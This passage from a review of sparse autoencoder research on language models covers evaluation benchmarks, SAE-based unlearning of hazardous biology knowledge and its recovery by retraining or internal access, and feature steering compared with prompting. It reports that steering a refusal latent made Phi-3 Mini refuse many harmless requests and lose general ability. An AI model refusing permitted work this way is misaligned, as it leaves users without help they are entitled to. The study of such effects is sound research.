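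In DeepMind's Gated SAE, from the same month, one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another estimates how strongly. A ReLU SAE does both together. Separating them stops the sparsity penalty from shrinking the large activations. In OpenAI's comparison with 32,768 latents, TopK had a better curve than ReLU and ProLU (which has a cutoff for each latent) and was comparable to Gated. In July, *Jumping Ahead* introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which also aimed to improve reconstruction fidelity.

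Lower reconstruction error at a given L0 has some value. Gao and colleagues found that when they fixed L0 and varied only the number of latents, the model reliably predicted text better when running on reconstructions with lower error. TopK improved text prediction even more than it improved reconstruction error. Lower error also means that any analysis based on the latents misses less of the activation.

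But the curve can improve without the latents becoming more useful. Gao and colleagues gave the extreme example of an SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of which can be active at a time. It could have a separate latent for every possible activation, achieving zero error with an L0 of 1, yet learn nothing about which concepts different activations share. Comparing the errors of dictionaries of different sizes is also unfair, because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to achieve.

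A less extreme problem, called feature absorption, occurs in real SAEs. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for pigs and another for mammals would activate both on text about pigs. Training can instead add the mammal direction to the pig latent's decoder and stop the mammal latent from firing on pigs. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent, so L0 falls and the curve improves. However, anyone using the "mammal" latent as a detector will miss the pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar case in which a latent for words beginning with S might fire on 95 percent of them and fail on an arbitrary 5 percent.

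Reconstruction error can also be dominated by a small part of the activation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few dimensions take unusually large values. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction divides as follows:

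total unexplained = w × (unexplained along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

When w is close to 1, errors outside the main direction hardly affect the total. In the middle layer of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the variance overall but left 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The effect varies widely between models and training methods. In DeepMind's later Gemma Scope 2 collection, the unexplained fraction outside the main direction was only about twice the reported total unexplained fraction.

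Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic encountered this mismatch in 2024 when they tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, to stop the SAE from underestimating large activations. It improved the proxy metrics but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons they could not identify. In their discussion of limitations, under "Inability to Evaluate", they wrote that they could scientifically study how to lower the training loss, but that it was unclear whether doing so brought them closer to what they cared about.

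Researchers therefore knew about the problem while ranking designs by the curve. They kept using it partly because it took little compute, needed no labels and gave the same kind of result for every SAE. Automated interpretability scores, an alternative in mid-2024, often could not separate one design from another, and they could be high for explanations that were too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" still scored highly, and they expected this kind of error to become more serious as larger dictionaries learned more specific latents.

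### Early tests with a known answer

A few groups looked for tasks on which they could check the latents against something other than the reconstruction. Board games were one option, because the state of the board is known exactly. Earlier researchers had worked out how Othello-GPT, a small model trained on Othello, represents its board. In early 2024, Robert Aizi tested SAEs on this model and titled his report "Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT". Adam Karvonen and others later turned board games into a benchmark for SAEs, but its scores apply only to models that play games.

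Makelov, Lange and Nanda (May 2024) studied GPT-2 small on the indirect object task with Alice and Bob. Other researchers had already worked out which parts of that model perform the task, so Makelov and his co-authors could use labels to build a supervised dictionary with directions for the known variables. They compared it with the dictionaries that SAEs had learned without labels. This comparison is much more demanding than one with PCA or random directions, because the supervised directions are fitted to the task. But researchers need to understand a task in detail before they can build the supervised dictionary, so the method is hard to extend to new tasks.

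OpenAI's group instead collected 61 classification datasets on subjects such as sentiment and language identification, and for each one looked for the single latent that best predicted the labels. The best latents predicted them substantially better than the best single dimensions of the residual stream, which showed that SAEs isolate concepts better than the model's own coordinates do. But a single dimension is a weak baseline under superposition, and the group could have used a probe on all the dimensions together.

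Gao and colleagues also deleted latents one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the model's next-token predictions. Deleting a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of the possible predictions, compared with about 60 percent for deleting a dimension of the residual stream. The best sparsity depended on the metric. Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) made them harder to explain with simple text patterns, but improved the classification results and narrowed the effects of deletion, until L0 came close to the number of residual stream dimensions.

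*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, March 2024) came closer to practical use with SHIFT, a method for stopping a classifier from relying on unwanted information. For example, a classifier trained to recognise people's professions from their biographies may learn to rely partly on gender if each profession in its training data is strongly associated with one gender. With SHIFT, researchers identify the latents that carry the unwanted information and set them to zero, which leaves the classifier to rely on the rest. Marks and colleagues demonstrated that this could remove unwanted correlations.

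The case suits SAEs well. Profession and gender occur together in the original data, so ordinary training does little to make the classifier separate them. If the SAE has learned separate latents for the two, a person can tell which are which by reading what the latents respond to. SHIFT relies on this readability, which a single probe direction doesn't offer.

In September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether open SAEs could be used to change one fact about an entity in GPT-2 small without changing related ones. For instance, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still associate it with the French language. Such a test can expose latents that look monosemantic but carry several facts. They used a trained mask to select which latents to change, so the outcome did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the latents.

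### SAEBench

By late 2024, there were many SAE designs and several ways to test them, but few designs had been through the same tests. SAEBench, first released in December 2024 and published as a paper in 2025, put eight measures into one package. Several of them adapted the earlier tests:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered at a given L0 | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction |
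| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier using one, two or five latents does on 35 labelled tasks |
| Absorption | How much of a concept such as "starts with S" is carried by latents other than the main ones |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person and leave others intact |
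| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted clue from a classifier, as in SHIFT |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's latents harms only the probe for that concept |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge while keeping other knowledge |

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on the same data in the same order. They used the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also varied L0 from 20 to 1,000, because many of the scores depend strongly on sparsity. If they had compared two designs at a single L0, they could have mistaken a difference in sparsity for an improvement in design.

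The main finding was that gains on proxy metrics did not reliably lead to better scores on the other tests. Among the larger dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with L0 below 100, BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, had the best reconstruction curve. It was followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts at several levels, ranked fifth on reconstruction, but within the usual range of L0 it performed best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and spurious correlation removal. P-anneal consistently beat Gated on absorption although its reconstructions were worse.

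The plain ReLU design was the worst at recovering the loss and scored worse than every other design on four of the task-based measures. Unexpectedly, with a large dictionary and an L0 above 200, it gave the best result of all when a classifier could use only one latent. A researcher choosing an SAE by its loss-recovery curve would have rejected it for that task.

The results for dictionary size are the most relevant to the scaling work of 2024. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for automated interpretability and loss recovered generally improved for every design. Absorption became worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs, but not Matryoshka, also became worse at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that feature splitting caused this decline. If a larger dictionary divides gender, for example, among many narrow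 latents, deleting the top 20 will leave more of it behind. But they found the same decline when they varied how many latents they deleted, so the fixed number was not the whole explanation.

A dictionary can therefore score better on the two standard proxies while becoming worse at isolating a concept. The evidence comes from dictionaries hundreds of times smaller than Anthropic's or OpenAI's largest, and all the SAEs were trained on the same amount of data, so the larger ones may have needed more training. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on spurious correlations also did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the relevant concepts poorly. The sparse-probing scores were close together, and according to Delisle and Tan's summary, Chanin (2026) later found noise and other faults in several benchmark metrics.

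SAEBench mainly compared SAEs with one another, but every chart also included PCA. In sparse probing, all the SAEs clearly beat classifiers restricted to the same number of residual-stream dimensions, which scored 0.65. On RAVEL, directions fitted with supervision scored 0.87, which Karvonen and colleagues treated as an upper reference point for SAEs.

They also reported that baseline methods did better than SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. They kept those tasks to cover a wide range of abilities, and put the details of the comparisons in an appendix. That was reasonable for a tool meant to help designers choose between SAEs, but the comparisons with baselines were more important for anyone deciding whether to use an SAE at all.

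## Can SAE features remove knowledge from a model?

SAEBench took its unlearning test from the earliest of the negative results, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024). Farrell and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of one hazardous subject without affecting anything else. They clamped latents that fired mainly on that subject, so text on other subjects should pass through largely unchanged. Fine-tuning can also suppress a subject, but it gives little insight into what has changed inside the model. With an SAE, a person can check what each latent responds to before clamping it. Farrell and colleagues hoped this would give more confidence that the knowledge was gone and not just harder to reach.

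### The test

Farrell and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark that covers biology relevant to weapons. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. They used two small chat models from Google, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2B answered 44 percent of the questions correctly, while guessing would give 25 percent. To find the questions it could answer without guessing, the researchers put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 questions that it got right every time.

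Even on these questions, some of the score reflects test-taking skill, which removing biology latents should not affect. With the question text removed, the model still chose the right option for 39 of the 172, whatever order the options were in. Across the whole benchmark, the longest option is correct 42 percent of the time.

To check for side effects, the researchers tested the model on questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 tokens of web text. Neither test shows whether the model can still answer harmless questions about biology.

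### Why zeroing a latent was not enough

Farrell and colleagues first studied a single latent halfway through the older model. It fired on text about evolution and natural selection, and they tested it on one WMDP-Bio question about a related topic. When they clamped the latent to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. At clamp values between −10 and −15, probability began to shift to one of the wrong answers, and by about −20 the model gave that answer a probability above 0.99. Performance on unrelated questions fell only when the clamp went below −30.

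The highest activation the researchers recorded for this latent was 10.88, so zeroing it could move the model's activation by at most 10.88 along the decoder direction. Clamping the latent at −20 moves the model's activation by 20 plus the latent's original activation, nearly three times as far at the maximum. The successful edit therefore did much more than remove the latent's contribution. Zeroing may have failed because other latents, or the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct, carried enough of the same information.

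The model's confidence in the wrong answer is another reason to doubt that the clamp removed the knowledge. A model that had lost the knowledge should guess, and get about 6 of the 24 orders right. The clamp changed the answer in 19 orders, and for other latents and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24. So for some questions, reordering the options was enough to bring back the right answer. Farrell and colleagues distinguished between destroying knowledge and replacing it with something false, and said it was unclear which was easier or more desirable.

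They also tested whether the latents were only detecting the subject, and the large negative clamp was then disrupting the model. They used the chosen latents to determine when to intervene, but clamped randomly selected latents instead. This worked much less well in Gemma 2 2B, so the particular decoder directions mattered. In the older model, random directions worked about as well as the chosen ones, which suggests that the SAE was useful there mainly as a detector.

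### The comparison with fine-tuning

The established method was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a few layers of the model. It pushes the activations towards a fixed random direction on hazardous text and trains them to stay unchanged on ordinary text.

Farrell and colleagues ran the comparison with a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. They discarded latents that fired on more than about 1 percent of tokens in Wikipedia text, then ranked the rest by how often they fired on hazardous text. They clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 latents to values as low as −100.

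The SAE could suppress about as many hazardous answers as RMU, but it reduced accuracy more on unrelated multiple-choice questions. It increased loss on web text less than RMU did. The researchers concluded that SAE-based unlearning would need a large change to either the SAEs or the intervention method.

Choosing latents by how much they fire can also mislead, because a latent may fire only on hazardous text even when ordinary text has a larger magnitude along its decoder direction. Suppose hazardous text has a value of 1 along that direction and ordinary text has a value of −2. A ReLU latent with a matching encoder fires only on the hazardous text, but ordinary text has four times as much squared magnitude along the direction, so a method that suppresses the whole direction will affect ordinary text more. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*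 (2026) found this mismatch at two of three stages in a model that generates text by gradually removing noise, using only 16 texts from each set. The clamp in the 2024 test partly avoids this problem because it acts only where a latent fires.

### Intervening only on suspicious prompts

In April 2025, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, reported that SAEs could beat RMU after all. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, checks the whole prompt before it intervenes. It computes

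ρ = tokens on which at least one chosen latent fires / all tokens in the prompt

and compares ρ with a threshold set so that about 95 percent of ordinary Wikipedia texts fall below it. If a prompt has 50 tokens and the chosen latents fire on 20 of them, ρ is 0.4. Above the threshold, the method clamps every chosen latent to a large negative value on every token. Below it, the model runs normally. The earlier method clamped a latent wherever it fired, even if the rest of the prompt had nothing to do with the subject.

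Muhamed and colleagues also changed how they selected latents. They scored each latent by its average squared activation, so a latent that fires strongly scores higher than one that fires equally often but weakly. They kept latents with a high ratio of hazardous-text score to ordinary-text score, then took the highest-scoring ones.

They compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B, using 522 hazardous questions and 305 unrelated ones that the original model answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. For each method, they reported the settings that removed the most correct answers to hazardous questions while keeping at least 99 percent of the correct answers to unrelated ones.

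| Method | Hazardous questions still correct | Unrelated questions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The new method came close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The table also supports the original negative result, because a different group, which wanted to show that SAEs could work, still found that the simple clamp did worse than RMU.

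Better selection of latents accounts for some of the improvement. With the clamp always on, it lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by an average of 8 percent compared with the older selection method. But strong clamps still harmed answers to unrelated questions until Muhamed and colleagues added the check on the whole prompt. Much of the advantage therefore comes from detecting prompts about the hazardous subject and leaving other prompts alone. This is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence that the latents isolate the knowledge itself.

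A fairer baseline would use a detector too, such as a linear probe that triggers a refusal. None of the baselines that Muhamed and colleagues used on WMDP-Bio had one. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) compares a different method with a control that uses the same detector but tells the model to decline. The instruction worked badly on a 1-billion-parameter model, whose replies still scored 0.80 on one test for recall of the answers it was supposed to forget. A system that returned a fixed refusal instead of the model's reply would not have this problem.

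The unrelated questions were also easy to tell apart from the hazardous ones, since they again covered history, geography, computer science and ageing, so a detector that blocked all of biology could have scored well. Muhamed and colleagues partly addressed this with a second benchmark. They trained Gemma to know the Harry Potter books, then tried to remove that knowledge while keeping its knowledge of a fan wiki. Its score on the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the wiki rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU barely reduced knowledge of the books, leaving the score at 32.6. The detector can therefore separate closely related material, at least when researchers have examples of both kinds. But the model's tendency to reproduce passages word for word fell by only 45 percent.

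In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues chose the latents without using hazardous text, by searching the latents' written explanations for "Biology" and picking 20. This version also beat RMU and the older clamp, and it relies on a dictionary that people can search, which a probe cannot offer. But the researchers tried a range of thresholds and reported the best, which was 60 percent for biology and 20 percent for cybersecurity. Someone without test questions would not know which threshold to use.

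*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) made a similar claim a month earlier, so the general approach has some support from a separate group. However, no independent group appears to have reproduced the gains in the table.

### Training the model to silence the latents

These clamps all leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamps. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses SAE latents to fine-tune the weights. It selects latents that fire more often and more strongly on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. It then trains the model to suppress those latents on hazardous text while keeping its activations on harmless text close to the original model's. After training, the model runs without the SAE.

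This test included questions on school and college biology, which the earlier comparisons had left out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | All MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
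| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |

Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings for each method and found that CRISP removed about as much hazardous knowledge as RMU while retaining more ordinary biology knowledge. This is the best evidence that SAE latents can make unlearning more selective. CRISP's advantage was much smaller for cybersecurity, where all the methods had similar trade-offs on Llama, and CRISP and RMU were comparable on Gemma.

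The comparison still does not show how much of the gain came from the SAE. Unlike RMU, CRISP also trained on a small set of sentences meant to keep the model's writing coherent. Another baseline, ELM, has its own training term for fluency and did worse than CRISP overall, but it differs in other ways too. A cleaner test would keep CRISP's training procedure and replace the latents with directions found by a simpler method. Ashuach and colleagues also did not compare CRISP with either of the earlier SAE methods.

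Reading the latents' explanations may not be enough to check an edit. Among the latents that CRISP selected in Gemma, Ashuach and colleagues found one with an explanation about flowers that also fired on text about viruses, and another with an explanation about financial crises that also fired on text about poisoning and terrorism. They suggested that either the latents mix several concepts or the explanations are incomplete.

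### Removing styles and objects from image models

SAEs had an earlier success with diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used SAEs to remove artistic styles and objects from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They scored each latent by its share of all latent activity on images with the concept minus its share on images without it. They then selected the highest-scoring latents and multiplied their activations by a negative number whenever they were unusually active.

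Cywiński and Deja reported state-of-the-art results on a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted unlearning in diffusion models among the "signs of life" for SAEs, but listed the 2024 biology test as a negative result.

The task was easier for an SAE in an important respect, because the training data consisted almost entirely of the concepts that Cywiński and Deja would later remove. They trained their SAEs without labels on activations from 81,600 prompts. Each prompt named one of the benchmark's 20 objects, and nearly all also named one of its 50 styles. The final test used different prompts but the same concepts. Gemma Scope's SAEs, by contrast, had to cover text of every kind, and hazardous biology was only a tiny part of it.

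Later work on image models has moved towards training the SAE with labels as well. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses supervised training, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training signal that separates latents by concept. Labels may improve removal, but the SAE then loses the ability to find concepts that nobody has listed.

### Whether the knowledge stays gone

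A model can score low on a fixed set of questions and still have the knowledge. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) left an SAE clamp on and, with full access to the model's internals, recovered 90 of 91 correct answers that the clamp had suppressed. The method they tested resembles the 2024 clamp, so the result does not directly apply to CRISP. However, Ashuach and colleagues did not guarantee that CRISP removes knowledge completely, and they left its resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

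Retraining is another way to recover knowledge. Muhamed and colleagues tested their guardrails by training models on the hazardous questions for ten passes. The model treated with RMU quickly regained its accuracy. When they applied the guardrails to an ordinary model only after this training, accuracy still rose, but slowly. When the guardrails were also active during training, accuracy stayed near chance until about the seventh pass. This protection depends on a company keeping control of the model and running the guardrails itself.

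RMU's poor result here fits other evidence that retraining can undo unlearning done by fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that RMU resisted retraining better with an added component that acts on smaller parts of the model's representations. An SAE method that beats plain RMU on this test may therefore not beat the best fine-tuning method. Researchers were still proposing new SAE methods in September 2026, including *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026).

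## Do SAE features steer a model better than prompting does?

SAE-based unlearning suppresses a subject by lowering the activations of latents. Steering more often raises the activation of one latent so that the model brings a concept into its answers, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude. In January 2025, a group mostly at Stanford University compared SAE steering with prompting on hundreds of concepts, and prompting did much better. Later work has raised the SAE scores considerably, but they are still lower than the scores for prompting.

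### How clamping works

Jørgensen and Hansen set out the usual procedure, which follows Anthropic's work of 2024. At every token position in the chosen layer, the researchers:

1. encode the activation x to get the list of latent activations z;
2. decode z to get the reconstruction x̂, and store the error e = x − x̂;
3. replace the chosen latent's activation with a fixed value α, leaving the others as they are;
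4. decode the edited list, add e, and pass the result to the rest of the model.

The three-colour example shows why the error matters. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, the activation is (0.8, 0.35), but the SAE reconstructs only (0.8, 0). The error, (0, 0.35), is the only remaining sign of green. Clamping the blue latent at 2 gives a decoded vector of (−0.2, −1.73), and adding the error gives (−0.2, −1.39). Without the error, the edit would erase green as well as add blue. In a language model, it would erase everything the SAE fails to reconstruct.

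Researchers usually set α as a multiple of the latent's highest recorded activation. If α is too low, the output doesn't change, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. A simpler variant skips the encoder and adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to x. This differs from clamping only on tokens where the latent is already active, because clamping replaces the existing activation, while the simpler variant adds to it.

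### Two warnings from late 2024

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether the technique from the Golden Gate experiments could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. In one test from *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024), the model completes the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while the researchers vary the strength of a latent labelled "Gender bias awareness".

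The study covered 29 latents related to social bias. According to *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a short summary on DAIR.AI's academy website, one latent for neutrality reduced bias on nine social dimensions without harming the quality of the text. But steering sometimes affected things other than its target. This is a problem for the whole approach, because people choose a latent by reading the texts that activate it, and those texts may not show what amplifying it will do.

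In November 2024, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*) measured the side effects of steering on general ability. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents on the model's sixth layer, then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which latents fired during its refusal. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They clamped each of these in turn, tested it on 250 other prompts, and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently.

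They compared this latent with a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to consider safety before responding. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Original model | System prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
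| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Correct answers, MMLU | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Correct answers, school mathematics | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Clamping at 10 increased refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts by 32 percentage points and of harmless ones by 35. So it mostly made the model refuse more of everything, including prompts like XSTest's "How can I kill a Python process?". The system prompt also increased both kinds of refusal on Wild Guard, by 11 and 12 points, but it left general ability almost unchanged.

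The loss of ability is harder to explain than the extra refusals. The model never refused a benchmark question, so its lower scores came from worse answers. Reconstruction error can't be the cause either, because O'Brien and colleagues added the error back. They suggested that refusal latents may be more entangled with general ability than people had thought. Holding the latent at a high value on every token, including those in arithmetic problems, may also have caused the loss. The unlearning method that intervened only on suspicious prompts avoided much of such damage.

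*Mind the Coherence Gap* reports a similar problem with Auto Steer, a feature-steering tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Across a range of behaviours, the tool produced considerably less coherent text than prompt engineering did.

### What AxBench measured

These studies each covered only a few behaviours. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that could compare many methods on arbitrary concepts. Its concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes written explanations of SAE latents. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, wrote these explanations for the Gemma Scope SAEs. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

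The choice of concepts helps SAEs because every concept comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it. But if the latent's description is wrong, the SAE steers the model towards the wrong thing, whereas prompting works directly from the description and the supervised methods train on examples of it.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses from the model they planned to steer. This gave the supervised methods 144 training examples per concept for less than one US cent.

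To test steering, they gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and generated responses at 14 different strengths. They chose the best strength for each concept using five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. GPT-4o mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

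overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent, relevant response that includes the concept awkwardly might get 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other ratings, for an overall score of 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If the same response leaves out the concept, its ratings are 0, 2 and 2. Their ordinary average would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean counts as 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by leaving the model unchanged, or by making it repeat "bridge" until the text is meaningless.

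The detection test used separate passages, including some difficult negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the four sites.

| Method | What it does | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
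|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Uses an instruction written by another language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
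| SAE | Uses the latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE with selection | Uses the latent that best separates the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | Trains a direction to classify the examples | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts per site. For detection, "prompting" means asking GPT-4o mini whether the concept is present.

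A response with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83 percent of the SAE responses got at least one zero. Prompting scores also rose with model size, from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAE scores hardly changed.

SAEs beat several supervised methods at steering, including linear probes. Probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. SAE steering also got slightly worse when Wu and colleagues chose latents using the training examples instead of the latents' labels, even though the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The rise in detection suggests that bad labels explain most of the SAE's poor original score.

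Difference-in-means had failed in Anthropic's 2024 comparison, which used only a handful of examples. With 144 examples, it beat SAEs on 59 percent of concepts, though its score was still low.

SAE steering scores may depend on how the intervention is done. The main SAE score comes from adding the decoder direction. When Wu and colleagues clamped the latent instead, the average fell to 0.088. This is puzzling because the two edits are the same wherever the latent is inactive, which should be most tokens for a sparse latent. Wu and colleagues also noticed an "odd trend" in which weak clamps had much the same effect as strong ones. The cause may be how they implemented clamping, so this result doesn't establish that clamping is inherently worse.

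Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the Neuronpedia labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the SAE scores. Both main replies are based on the idea that better-chosen latents or labels would make the test fairer to SAEs.

### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025) that people had been steering with the wrong latents. They distinguished input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make the model more likely to output particular tokens.

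Their test starts by projecting a latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. The *input score* is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that appear in this list. For the *output score*, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly boost the latent. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list and calculate

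(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The score is how much higher this value is than in the unsteered model. It is close to 1 if boosting the latent makes the model nearly certain to produce one of the expected tokens.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. It fired on the word "primary", but boosting it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Boosting it by a suitable amount made the model produce a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few latents scored high on both measures. High input scores were common in the first half of the model, and high output scores were common in the last third. This may be relevant to O'Brien and colleagues' choice of an early layer.

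Arad and colleagues then returned to AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B and discarded latents with an output score below 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues' rerun with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
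| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered SAEs scored about three times as high as in AxBench, and beat ReFT-r1 in layer 31. But the filter explains only part of the increase, since three-quarters of the increase in layer 31 had already appeared in the rerun without a filter. Arad and colleagues suggested that the unfiltered rerun scored higher because it used a different sample of instructions or because the judge was unstable. If repeating a test can raise a score from 0.140 to 0.387, comparing new SAE results with baselines copied from the old test is risky.

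Arad and colleagues also averaged the SAE scores over only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, whereas the baseline scores cover all 500. Prompting and LoRA might also do better on just those concepts. When a latent fails, the filter offers no replacement, so someone who needs that concept still has no latent for steering towards it. Even a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of a random sample of latents from every layer.

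The filter results do show that a latent's effect on the output is a better guide to steering than the texts on which it fires. Later work supports this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, choosing the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best strategy. Other latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe can steer about as well, which suggests using latents together when a concept is split across them.

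A latent may also lack any consistent effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many different contexts and measured the change in the model's next-token scores. In three kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, few latents changed the scores in the same direction each time. Latents tied to facts, such as a city's country, had somewhat organised effects, but those involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt did not. Copying favours a different token whenever the word is different. The study removed latents instead of boosting them, so it may not predict exactly what happens under strong steering, but it gives a reason to expect that boosting a latent the same way in every context will often be unreliable.

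### Relabelling latents with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen say in the title of their May 2026 paper that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". They replaced the Neuronpedia labels with tags people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. A post about baseball, for example, might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

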